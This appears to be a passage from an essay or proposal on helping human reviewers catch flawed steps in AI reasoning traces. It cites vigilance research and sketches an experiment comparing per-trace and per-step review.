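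Motivation can also reduce missed errors, though sometimes only by making people more willing to flag something. Kunar and colleagues had students without medical training look for cancers in mammograms, 4% of which contained one. The researchers falsely told some students that they were missing about 40% of cancers when most people miss 20%. Those students then missed fewer cancers but flagged more healthy images, and their ability to tell the two apart did not change significantly. In another experiment, students missed fewer cancers when the researchers emphasised the medical importance of the task. A reviewer who knows that a reasoning trace will be used to set a drug dose, for example, might read it more carefully.

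An interface could also reduce misplaced trust by hiding the model's final answer until the reviewer has judged the steps. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its decision before forming their own. The steps could still be worded persuasively, but reviewers would not excuse flawed reasoning because the answer looked correct.

Researchers could test whether step-by-step verdicts help by having reviewers read 50 traces, only one or two of which are flawed. Half the reviewers would give one verdict per trace and half would give one per step, and within each group some would see raw traces and others organised ones. If step-by-step verdicts reduced misses equally in both layouts, they would probably be working by making reviewers pay attention. If they reduced misses only in organised traces, having to judge each step may help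 only when reviewers can find that step's premises.
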